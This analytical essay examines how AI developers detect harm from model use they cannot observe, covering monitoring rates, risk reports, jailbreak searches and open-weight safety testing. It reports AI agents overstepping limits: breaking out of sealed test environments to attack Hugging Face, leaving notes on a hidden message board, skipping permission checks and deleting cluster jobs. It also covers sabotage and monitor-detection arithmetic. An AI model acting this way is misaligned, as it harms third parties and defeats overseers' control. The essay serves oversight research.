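The monitors flag the cases that look most concerning, and researchers read about 50 cases a week by hand. According to rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents happened in traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%.

These figures are shares of traffic, not the chance of catching an incident. An agent that works for 30 hours makes a great many requests, so a small sample may well include some of them. But a monitor can check a request and fail to detect a problem.

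Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the lapse to monitoring that concentrated on internal coding agents and neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In the August risk report, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that was behaving very badly. As thezvi objected, nobody had noticed the unintended internet access until OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and only six contained a break-in. Still, the objection is strong, because anyone who knew the exercise and read even one of those six transcripts should have raised an alarm.

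### The agents that deleted the jobs

In another case in the August report, by contrast, staff noticed the harm but had no record of its cause. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which ran without the usual permission checks because of outdated instructions. Anthropic's monitors did not cover those agents either. People discovered them only after one deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster.

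Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The difference matters for a safety argument because carelessness and deliberate sabotage of other people's work call for different remedies. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

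If the agents had done something less disruptive, such as copying a file, they would probably have finished their work without anyone knowing they existed.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI had alerts and stored transcripts, and its staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests inside an environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI has published a detailed chronology:

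- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
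- **July 5.** The agents' heavy activity had knocked out an internal software server. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer worried about its own data.
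- **July 19.** A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face.
- **July 20.** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack.

OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on July 21. It had made the connection nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first signs. The people who saw the early signs did not recognise them as part of a serious incident, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board. It acknowledges that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

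Hugging Face did much better at noticing. Its security software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system but said that the company did not know which model the system used. Identifying the model is the fourth step in the chain from harm to revision, and Hugging Face could not complete it alone, even with expert staff and excellent logs.

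The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. Both investigations had found the same two credentials, OpenAI server name, and outside account that the agents had used. If a criminal had run the same attack with an open-weight model on a private computer, Hugging Face would have had the same 17,000 events but no other company's records to compare them with.

OpenAI later reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence about whether those methods would catch a different one.

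### Late discovery and the second chance

| Case | Time before the developer understood | What exposed it | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback platforms | About 11 months | Not reported | Transcripts, but no flags |
| Contractors' API key | Several weeks | An outside tip | Logs |
| Tests, January incident | About 7 months | Gathering files for METR | Transcripts |
| Tests, April incident | About 3 months | A search after OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts |
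| Unlogged agents | Not reported | Deleted jobs | No monitoring record |
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days | A security alert, then matching credentials | Transcripts and saved files |

The cases in this table show that an AI developer can hold a complete record of a serious incident for months without knowing the incident happened. A safety argument therefore can't assume that a developer who keeps logs would notice an incident. The table is not enough to calculate a detection probability. It leaves out incidents that are still undiscovered, so the true delays are probably longer, and problems that monitors caught within minutes, which companies have less reason to publish.

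These developers had a second chance to find the incidents because they had kept their records long enough. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as it normally does with unflagged text from ordinary API customers, those from the January and April incidents would have been gone when it began its search on July 23. With the same 30-day limit, a review of the feedback platforms in April 2026 would have covered only the last of the eleven months.

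A developer can search most customer traffic for missed incidents only for a short time, and it cannot go back to traffic under zero data retention at all. For a model on a customer's own network, or a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, only the operator could search past use, and only if it had kept logs. The developer could publish a description of the problem and ask operators to search their logs.

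### Why customers' use may be different

The break-ins probably overstate how often models attack outsiders in ordinary use. Anthropic had told Claude to hack something and had turned off the safeguards that customers get. The exercises reward persistence, and Anthropic runs them many thousands of times. It believes the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. Both companies had an interest in finding ordinary use safer than the tests, but that conclusion is consistent with how the tests were run.

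The feedback platforms also differ from ordinary use. Contractors are paid to talk to a model, and they ask different questions than a pharmacist with a real patient would.

It is less clear whether developers notice harm more often than their customers do. A developer's staff know whose model they are using and can report a problem directly to the team that trained it, while a hospital has to go through several more steps before the developer hears about one. But nobody was waiting for the results of most of these test runs, whereas many customers read a model's output and complain when it is wrong. A bank whose agent deleted its jobs would probably notice as quickly as Anthropic did, but the developer would find out only if the bank reported it.

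## How published risk assessments treat usage developers cannot observe

Anthropic and OpenAI overlooked serious incidents in their own test environments, where they had the transcripts. Their published safety documents also have to deal with customers whose transcripts they will never have. Four questions show how well a document does that:

1. Does the developer name the kinds of use it cannot observe?
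2. Does it estimate how much use that is?
3. Does it say how far its conclusion depends on somebody noticing harm?
4. Does it say what evidence would change the conclusion?

The developer of the pharmacists' model could answer all four in a paragraph. It could say that 40% of questions come from hospitals with zero data retention (ZDR), where it would hear about perhaps one in 100 serious poisonings. It could add that it therefore relies on the marked test answers rather than on a lack of complaints, and that it will withdraw its claim if more than six of the next 5,000 answers are dangerous.

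Anthropic's risk reports answer more of these questions than most safety documents do, which also makes them easier to criticise. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its models. In the February 2026 report, it rated four catastrophic risks. It called the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by its own models "very low". The report has no chapter on cyberattacks, as rud.is points out, although they make up much of the misuse Anthropic has caught. Anthropic assesses them under a separate compliance framework.

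### Sabotage in other people's organisations

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps to write security software might plant a weakness in it. Anthropic described eight ways this could happen, six of them inside Anthropic. In the other two, a model sabotages research at another AI developer or slants the information that reaches decision-makers in a major government.

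Anthropic named two kinds of customer it could not monitor closely. It described their importance only in relative terms and gave no figures for how much either group used Claude. It expected a substantial part of the total risk to come from its own use of its models, and a large majority of the risk from use outside AI developers to come from governments.

Inside Anthropic, software reviewed at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code. For outside users, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only ordinary ways to report problems, including an email address, a form for security flaws, rewards for finding weaknesses, and informal contact with researchers. All of these depend on an outsider noticing something odd and reporting it.

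Anthropic acknowledged that it was far less able to monitor other organisations than itself. It still thought that steps towards catastrophe would have "a fairly good chance of being detected by their operators". They might read the plan in the model's visible reasoning, or notice clumsy or inexplicable behaviour.

Anthropic graded monitoring as a "moderate" safeguard at AI developers and a "weak" one in governments without explaining the difference, even though the passages about the two are almost word for word the same. A plausible reason is that engineers at an AI company routinely read code and might spot a strange change, while an official reading a briefing can't easily tell that the model left out an inconvenient report.

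The "moderate" grade for competitors' monitoring is harder to defend when compared with the grades Anthropic gave its own safeguards. Anthropic also gave "moderate" to its defences against weaknesses a model might plant in its code, where it has automated reviewers and mandatory human review, and only "weak" to its monitoring for a rogue copy of a model running on its own computers. The grades show how much each safeguard adds to the argument rather than how well it works, so they don't have to match. But Anthropic was relying on its competitors' monitoring, which it could not inspect, about as much as on its own.

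Operators also see less than the term "visible reasoning" suggests. According to rud.is, Anthropic has by default given customers a summary of the model's reasoning since Claude Opus 4, because competitors could use the full text to train copies. With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between its actions. A summary would probably preserve an explicit plan to plant a backdoor, but it might well omit the odd remark that would make a careful reader suspicious.

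An operator that notices sabotage may also not tell Anthropic. Another AI company has an unusual reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing frontier models and a report might reveal a breach.

Anthropic's argument relied partly on detection, but it thought sabotage unlikely mainly because its tests had found no hidden goals that would lead Claude to attempt it. For governments, it considered this "largely sufficient to rule out risk". But its evidence about how Claude behaves when working for a government or another AI company came from what it called "very lightweight" assessments. Limited visibility into government use had also made realistic testing harder, so a developer that cannot see how customers use its model has weaker tests as well as fewer reports.

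### What would change Anthropic's mind

The February report answers the fourth question well. It lists 13 claims that Anthropic's sabotage argument depended on, with an example of what would undermine each. Some examples are precise. Anthropic would worry if a new model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an ordinary one. It would also worry if it deployed a model in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of the model's behaviour.

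Anthropic can check most of these claims itself. Only one is specifically about customers, namely that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic would reconsider that claim if it gained "credible evidence" of such reliance on any language model in a government where Claude is deployed.

Evidence of how much military commanders rely on Claude is the right thing to look for, but Anthropic might never see it because it cannot read prompts on classified networks. The press reports about Claude's military uses don't show whether commanders relied on it heavily or merely consulted it.

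### Weapons, filters and a list of places to check

Anthropic's argument about known chemical and biological weapons concerns malicious people rather than malicious models. Anthropic argued that its weaker models would give an attacker little help even without safeguards. That claim doesn't depend on detecting misuse, so it applies equally to a customer with ordinary logs and to one on an isolated network.

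For the stronger models, Anthropic relied mainly on real-time classifiers. It assumed that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. This assumption is important because it means that a short-lived hole in the filters matters little. In 2025 Anthropic had predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It thought it "very likely" that it would notice if such jailbreaks were far more common, so the claim depends on its ability to detect them.

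In 2025 Anthropic also described offline monitoring as a possible way to find jailbreaks that people were using. By February it had "de-emphasized" this, saying it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". That may have been a fair use of limited staff if flagged conversations rarely led to a fix. But it left Anthropic more dependent on people who volunteered their discoveries and on searching for people who didn't.

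One check in the February report works very well for unobserved use. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's, and confirms that the classifiers block the same content on all three. If a filter is missing on one of them, a test prompt gets through even if no user has sent a similar one, and Anthropic doesn't need to read customers' text. But the check works only where Anthropic runs it. It didn't cover the feedback platforms, where the classifiers had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published the report.

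### What the August report corrected

Anthropic said in February that it periodically inventoried where its models were deployed and watched for differences between those places. According to The Next Web, it acknowledged in August that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

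A developer can honestly list its blind spots and still leave out the one where the problem is, as happened with the feedback platforms. Anthropic had named the customers whose staff could use Claude without the filters, and had given rough numbers for them, but it had not thought of its own contractors.

It is hard to say how large a correction this was. thezvi complains that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low", so the choice comes down to impressions. Even Anthropic has mixed the two up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the models' alignment risk as "low" although the body said "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic's August report moved the misalignment rating to "low".

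This change was separate from the correction about weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it was allowing for uncertainty. thezvi found those arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards "medium".

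The August report also explained the role of detection much more clearly. Anthropic argued that a model trying to cause serious harm inside the company would probably need many attempts. Many of these would happen in monitored settings, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the rest.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the monitors read. If they read a share s of the attempts and recognise a fraction q of those they read, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

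1 − (1 − sq)ⁿ

Suppose the monitors detect half of the bad behaviour in the traffic they check. Anthropic sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, and at that rate it would take 23 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 0.2%, the rate for the traffic where the cybersecurity incidents happened, it would take about 3,000. An attempt usually involves many requests, any of which might be sampled, so the real numbers are probably lower.

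If a customer has zero data retention or runs the model on its own network, s is zero, and no number of attempts would be enough for Anthropic to detect one unless the customer noticed it and reported it. Anthropic was right to apply the argument only to its internal use. For customers, it argued that their use was probably smaller in volume and more cautious than its own. Customers must send far more requests in total than Anthropic's staff do, so the comparison presumably concerns work in which a model has a lot of access and freedom. That may be true, but Anthropic cannot measure it at the customers it cannot see.

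Much of the August argument depends on the claim that current models are not good at misbehaving secretly. thezvi notes that Anthropic itself said several other claims would fail if this one did. Disclosing this is helpful because a developer can keep testing the claim without evidence from customers.

### Retention returns

In February Anthropic played down the analysis of stored traffic, but by August it was defending its 30-day retention rule. According to rud.is, Anthropic said it had seen thieves use a stolen account or access key to attack the customer who owned it, and had caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

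The change is smaller than it looks, because the February passage was about finding jailbreaks that might help someone build a weapon, while the case for retention was mostly about cyberattacks and stolen accounts, where a pattern of use is often the only evidence. Still, the change means that Anthropic's safety argument came to depend more on detection over the summer. Less than three weeks after the August report, Anthropic exempted eligible customers from the retention rule. A report published every three to six months will be out of date after changes like that. Anthropic could list the customers or products that each safeguard covers and update the list whenever the terms change.

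### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is a set of rules, so it doesn't assess how people use models already on sale. None of the 2025 versions estimated how much use the company could not see. The companies may have revised them since.

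The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can make earlier safety findings inapplicable. It lists user monitoring as one possible safeguard and commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if the company finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. It doesn't explain how OpenAI would get such evidence from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI was more direct about the limits of its safeguards for these customers when it announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026.

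Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels, and a further review as new evidence arrives after release. When Gemini runs on an air-gapped network, Google has only the evidence the operator sends it.

Meta designed its February 2025 framework with open releases in mind. The most serious category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta makes that judgement before release, which suits a company that cannot observe how its models are used afterwards. xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That target covers xAI's whole system, including its filters, so meeting it would be weak evidence of how the weights behave on their own.

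| Document | Names unobserved use? | Estimates its size? | Weight on detection | What would change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage | Other AI developers and governments | Only in relative terms | "Moderate" at AI developers, "weak" in governments | 13 listed claims, one specifically about customers |
| Anthropic, February 2026: known weapons | Users exempt from the filters, but not contractors | Rough numbers of exempt users | Needed to know how often jailbreaks appear | New jailbreaks, leaked keys, a change in how much help attackers need |
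| Anthropic, August 2026 | Adds the feedback platforms | About 50,000 people on those platforms; customers only in words | Heavy inside Anthropic; 30 days' retention for some models | Above all, evidence that models can misbehave secretly |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks, 2025 | In part, mainly the release of weights | No | Not stated | Mainly the results of capability tests |

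### Developers of open-weight models

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, is unusually clear about use outside the developer's control. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, roughly level with an older OpenAI model, and as much better when combined with DeepSeek's external risk controls. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without those controls and has only its moderate level of safety unless they add their own. The paper does not estimate how many people add them.

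Mistral and Zhipu signed the commitments that governments announced at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign them. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded AI companies in the summer of 2025, it found no published framework from Zhipu or DeepSeek.

A company may have assessed a model's risks without publishing the assessment. Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on any model that poses systemic risk but doesn't require it to publish the report in full. That may satisfy a regulator, but a hospital choosing between Mistral's model and Alibaba's can't compare unpublished reports.

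### What outside reviewers have checked

METR has reviewed more of Anthropic's risk assessments than any other outsider. When *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) first rated the sabotage risk "very low", Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered one chapter of the February report. METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. The criticism is important but has little bearing on unobserved use, because the chapter relied on what the models could not yet do rather than on monitoring.

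In a separate test, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that reviews AI use inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, so thezvi concluded that the result wasn't good news. rud.is reports that Anthropic describes the known weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search results and training data for future models. That is a good reason, but it means readers can't judge how well the monitoring works. The test also covered use inside Anthropic, so it doesn't show how well anyone monitors customers' use.

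Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can order an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web reports that it did not do so in August. Anthropic did ask Mythos 5 to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model produced a critique in 24 minutes. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident the model considered among the most informative. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the critique, but a review by its own model does not replace an independent one.

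Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three break-ins it had found in its tests were the only ones. A fourth came to light in August.

### Trusting the operator

The best evidence for Anthropic's trust in operators comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between July 25 and 28, it ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs, models took action against real targets. According to rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute noticed and reported these actions within about three weeks, before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic took the incident into account in its August rating.

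But the institute specialises in testing AI models and was looking for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic is just as expert, yet it took months to notice break-ins in its own exercises. A town council or a pharmacy chain would presumably be worse than either at noticing harm, except when the harm interrupts its work. "Fairly good chance" seems reasonable for an expert operator who is watching closely, but optimistic for most others.

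### Trusting the customer vetting

Vetting reduces the share of users with bad intentions, but the risk also depends on the number of users. If one vetted person in a million would try to misuse an unfiltered model to build a weapon, there is about a 1% chance of finding one among the 10,000 users that Anthropic allowed one life sciences company. Among two million people with security clearances, there would be about two. To give the same assurance, the government's vetting would have to be 200 times better than the company's.

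Vetting therefore works best with small groups. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted only the people who need unfiltered access at large organisations, rather than the whole organisation. In case vetting fails, it also monitors exempt customers' use and looks for leaked access keys, but it can't monitor use at all on the classified networks that host Claude Gov.

The vetting also has to be carried out. Anthropic left it to the vendors that supplied its contractors, and acknowledged in August that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. According to The Next Web, a role testing the models' safeguards would have been enough.

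### Searching for known failures

Anthropic pays firms to search the public internet and the dark web for jailbreaks that defeat its filters, markets that sell them, and leaked keys. It also offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any question in a given field, and more than 100 hackers a month take part. In February Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its stronger filters in May 2025.

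The search is good evidence about publicly known jailbreaks. Anthropic defines "publicly known" as easy to find with an internet search, so a competent search has a high chance of finding any jailbreak that fits the definition. It is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that its firms may have found none in private forums either because none existed or because the firms had not got into the right forums.

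The reward helps because people can earn money by disclosing jailbreaks they find, but someone who wants to use one for a weapon has other priorities. Experts also seem to find jailbreaks that the programme misses. thezvi concluded from the August report that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

A search for jailbreaks that people post or sell would not have found the gap on the feedback platforms, because nobody there needed a jailbreak to get past the filters. The developer of an open-weight model would learn even less from such a search, because users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

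### Comparing with rivals

A developer can also argue that its unobserved users could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes between marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The distinction matters most where nobody can observe use. If a criminal with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) account could do just as well with a downloaded model, the developer's inability to see how the account is used adds little marginal risk.

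Used alone, though, the marginal argument excuses every developer. If four companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, and all four stay on the market. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe has this weakness. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February Anthropic avoided the problem by claiming that its ratings held for both kinds of risk, a harder claim to defend.

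The argument also doesn't work for a company whose model is ahead of the rest. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a criminal who gets unobserved access to the best closed model gets a head start of roughly that length. After that, the comparison becomes fair, but by then the developer will probably be selling a newer model.

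## Arguments from limited capability and worst-case testing

A developer that cannot see how people use its model can still argue that the model, even with every safeguard removed, could not give a capable user enough help to cause a catastrophe. This is called an inability argument. The evidence for it comes from tests before release, so it does not depend on anybody noticing harm.

In 2024, AI developers relied mainly on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). The chatbot safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched is also an inability argument. It names dangerous abilities as "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has not reached any of them.

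Inability arguments address misuse but not accidental errors. A model too weak to help a poisoner may also be too weak to spot that two medicines are dangerous together, so the developer of the pharmacists' model would still need the model's marked test answers.

### The steps and their assumptions

*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. For example, a developer might want to show that its model couldn't help an amateur shut down a hospital's network.

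1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways to do it with an unrestricted copy of the model. This assumes that the team is about as inventive as real attackers. A team that never thinks of stealing a supplier's password will never test whether the model can help with that.
2. The team designs "proxy tasks", such as breaking into a practice network. This assumes that a model that fails these tasks would also fail in a real attack, so the tasks must not be harder than the real thing.
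3. The developer trains the model to do the tasks, and it still fails. This assumes that the training drew out everything the model can do.
4. The developer argues that the model will go on failing after release. This assumes that later modifications and tools will add little.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little when users can train the refusals away. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the refusals away themselves, which they called malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

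They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker with the larger model, using OpenAI's best internal training methods:

- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its scores on general tests held up.
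- They trained it on biology questions with a web browser. The training data included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors, because finding such errors was the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind experts.
- They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and blocked the websites that published the solutions.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" mainly compares gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the paper also compares gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

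On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on hacking, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

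OpenAI concluded that the model was below High in both fields and released it. The study is strong evidence that few attackers could have done much better at the time, since few had OpenAI's skills or equipment. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their supporting software was simple, and that they didn't try restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

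### What the outside reviewers questioned

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11.

METR (2025) published its own account, which OpenAI had the right to review first. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

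METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, falling short only on a test of finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's claim that a model was below High in biology therefore depended heavily on one skill. A reviewer suggested dropping that test because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added a new test of similar skills, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. When METR asked again about the criteria, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see every score in the study but cannot tell how close the model came to the High threshold.

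METR also noted that the imagined attacker was not the only risk. A biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI had left that case out of scope.

### Later releases and better open models

Other developers have since used parts of OpenAI's approach. In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. This is the first part of OpenAI's method. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, but Thinking Machines doesn't mention doing this with Inkling. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

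Z.AI, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November, Z.AI and the Beijing-based group Concordia AI published guidance for such releases, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. It reports no results of such a test for GLM-5.3.

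Open models have become much better at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release openly in late July.

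| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open weights, June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable closed US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss never completed an attack from start to finish. Eleven months later, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access. The results aren't on the same scale because OpenAI used different simulated networks, and the simulated network "The Last Ones" has no defenders to notice an intruder.

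A narrower inability claim might still have been true of Kimi K3. In a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. But such claims may not stay true for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

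### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer whose model would be too capable can try to train one without the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Software flagged the documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter discarded all of these, while a milder one had a second program check some of them first.

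The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests and far worse on questions about the filtered topics. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still resisted the attacks, while earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

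This is the most encouraging result for open-weight safety so far, but the attacks were cheap. Each took about 17 hours on two processors, or very roughly $100 of rented computing, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts, a possibility that Thinking Machines also raises.

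A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. But a model may still help by explaining the text.

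Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

Filtering may also work less well in specialised scientific models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) reported that filtering in protein models was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Such models are usually smaller and cheaper to train than leading language models, which may make it easier to restore the missing knowledge.

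### Safeguards that have to survive modification

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to keep working after someone retrains the model. Some make refusals harder to remove. Others use unlearning, an attempt to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a trained model.

So far, attackers have usually beaten these defences. According to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods, and unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it. In one case, training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. Researchers have also overestimated some defences because they tested them badly.

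Users can even remove a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital could therefore remove the protection by adapting a model to its own documents.

Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous abilities to one part of a model that the developer can leave out of the release, but this has worked only at small scale. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation, which nobody has demonstrated on a leading model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be. For now, developers should assume in testing that a model's safeguards will fail,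 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss's refusals.

### From test scores to the laboratory

The second step of an inability argument infers that a model can't cause harm because it failed a test. This is easier to defend than inferring that a model can cause harm because it passed. A model that can't find the error in a written protocol probably can't rescue a novice's failed experiment, but one that finds the error still might not help a novice with shaky hands and a contaminated dish.

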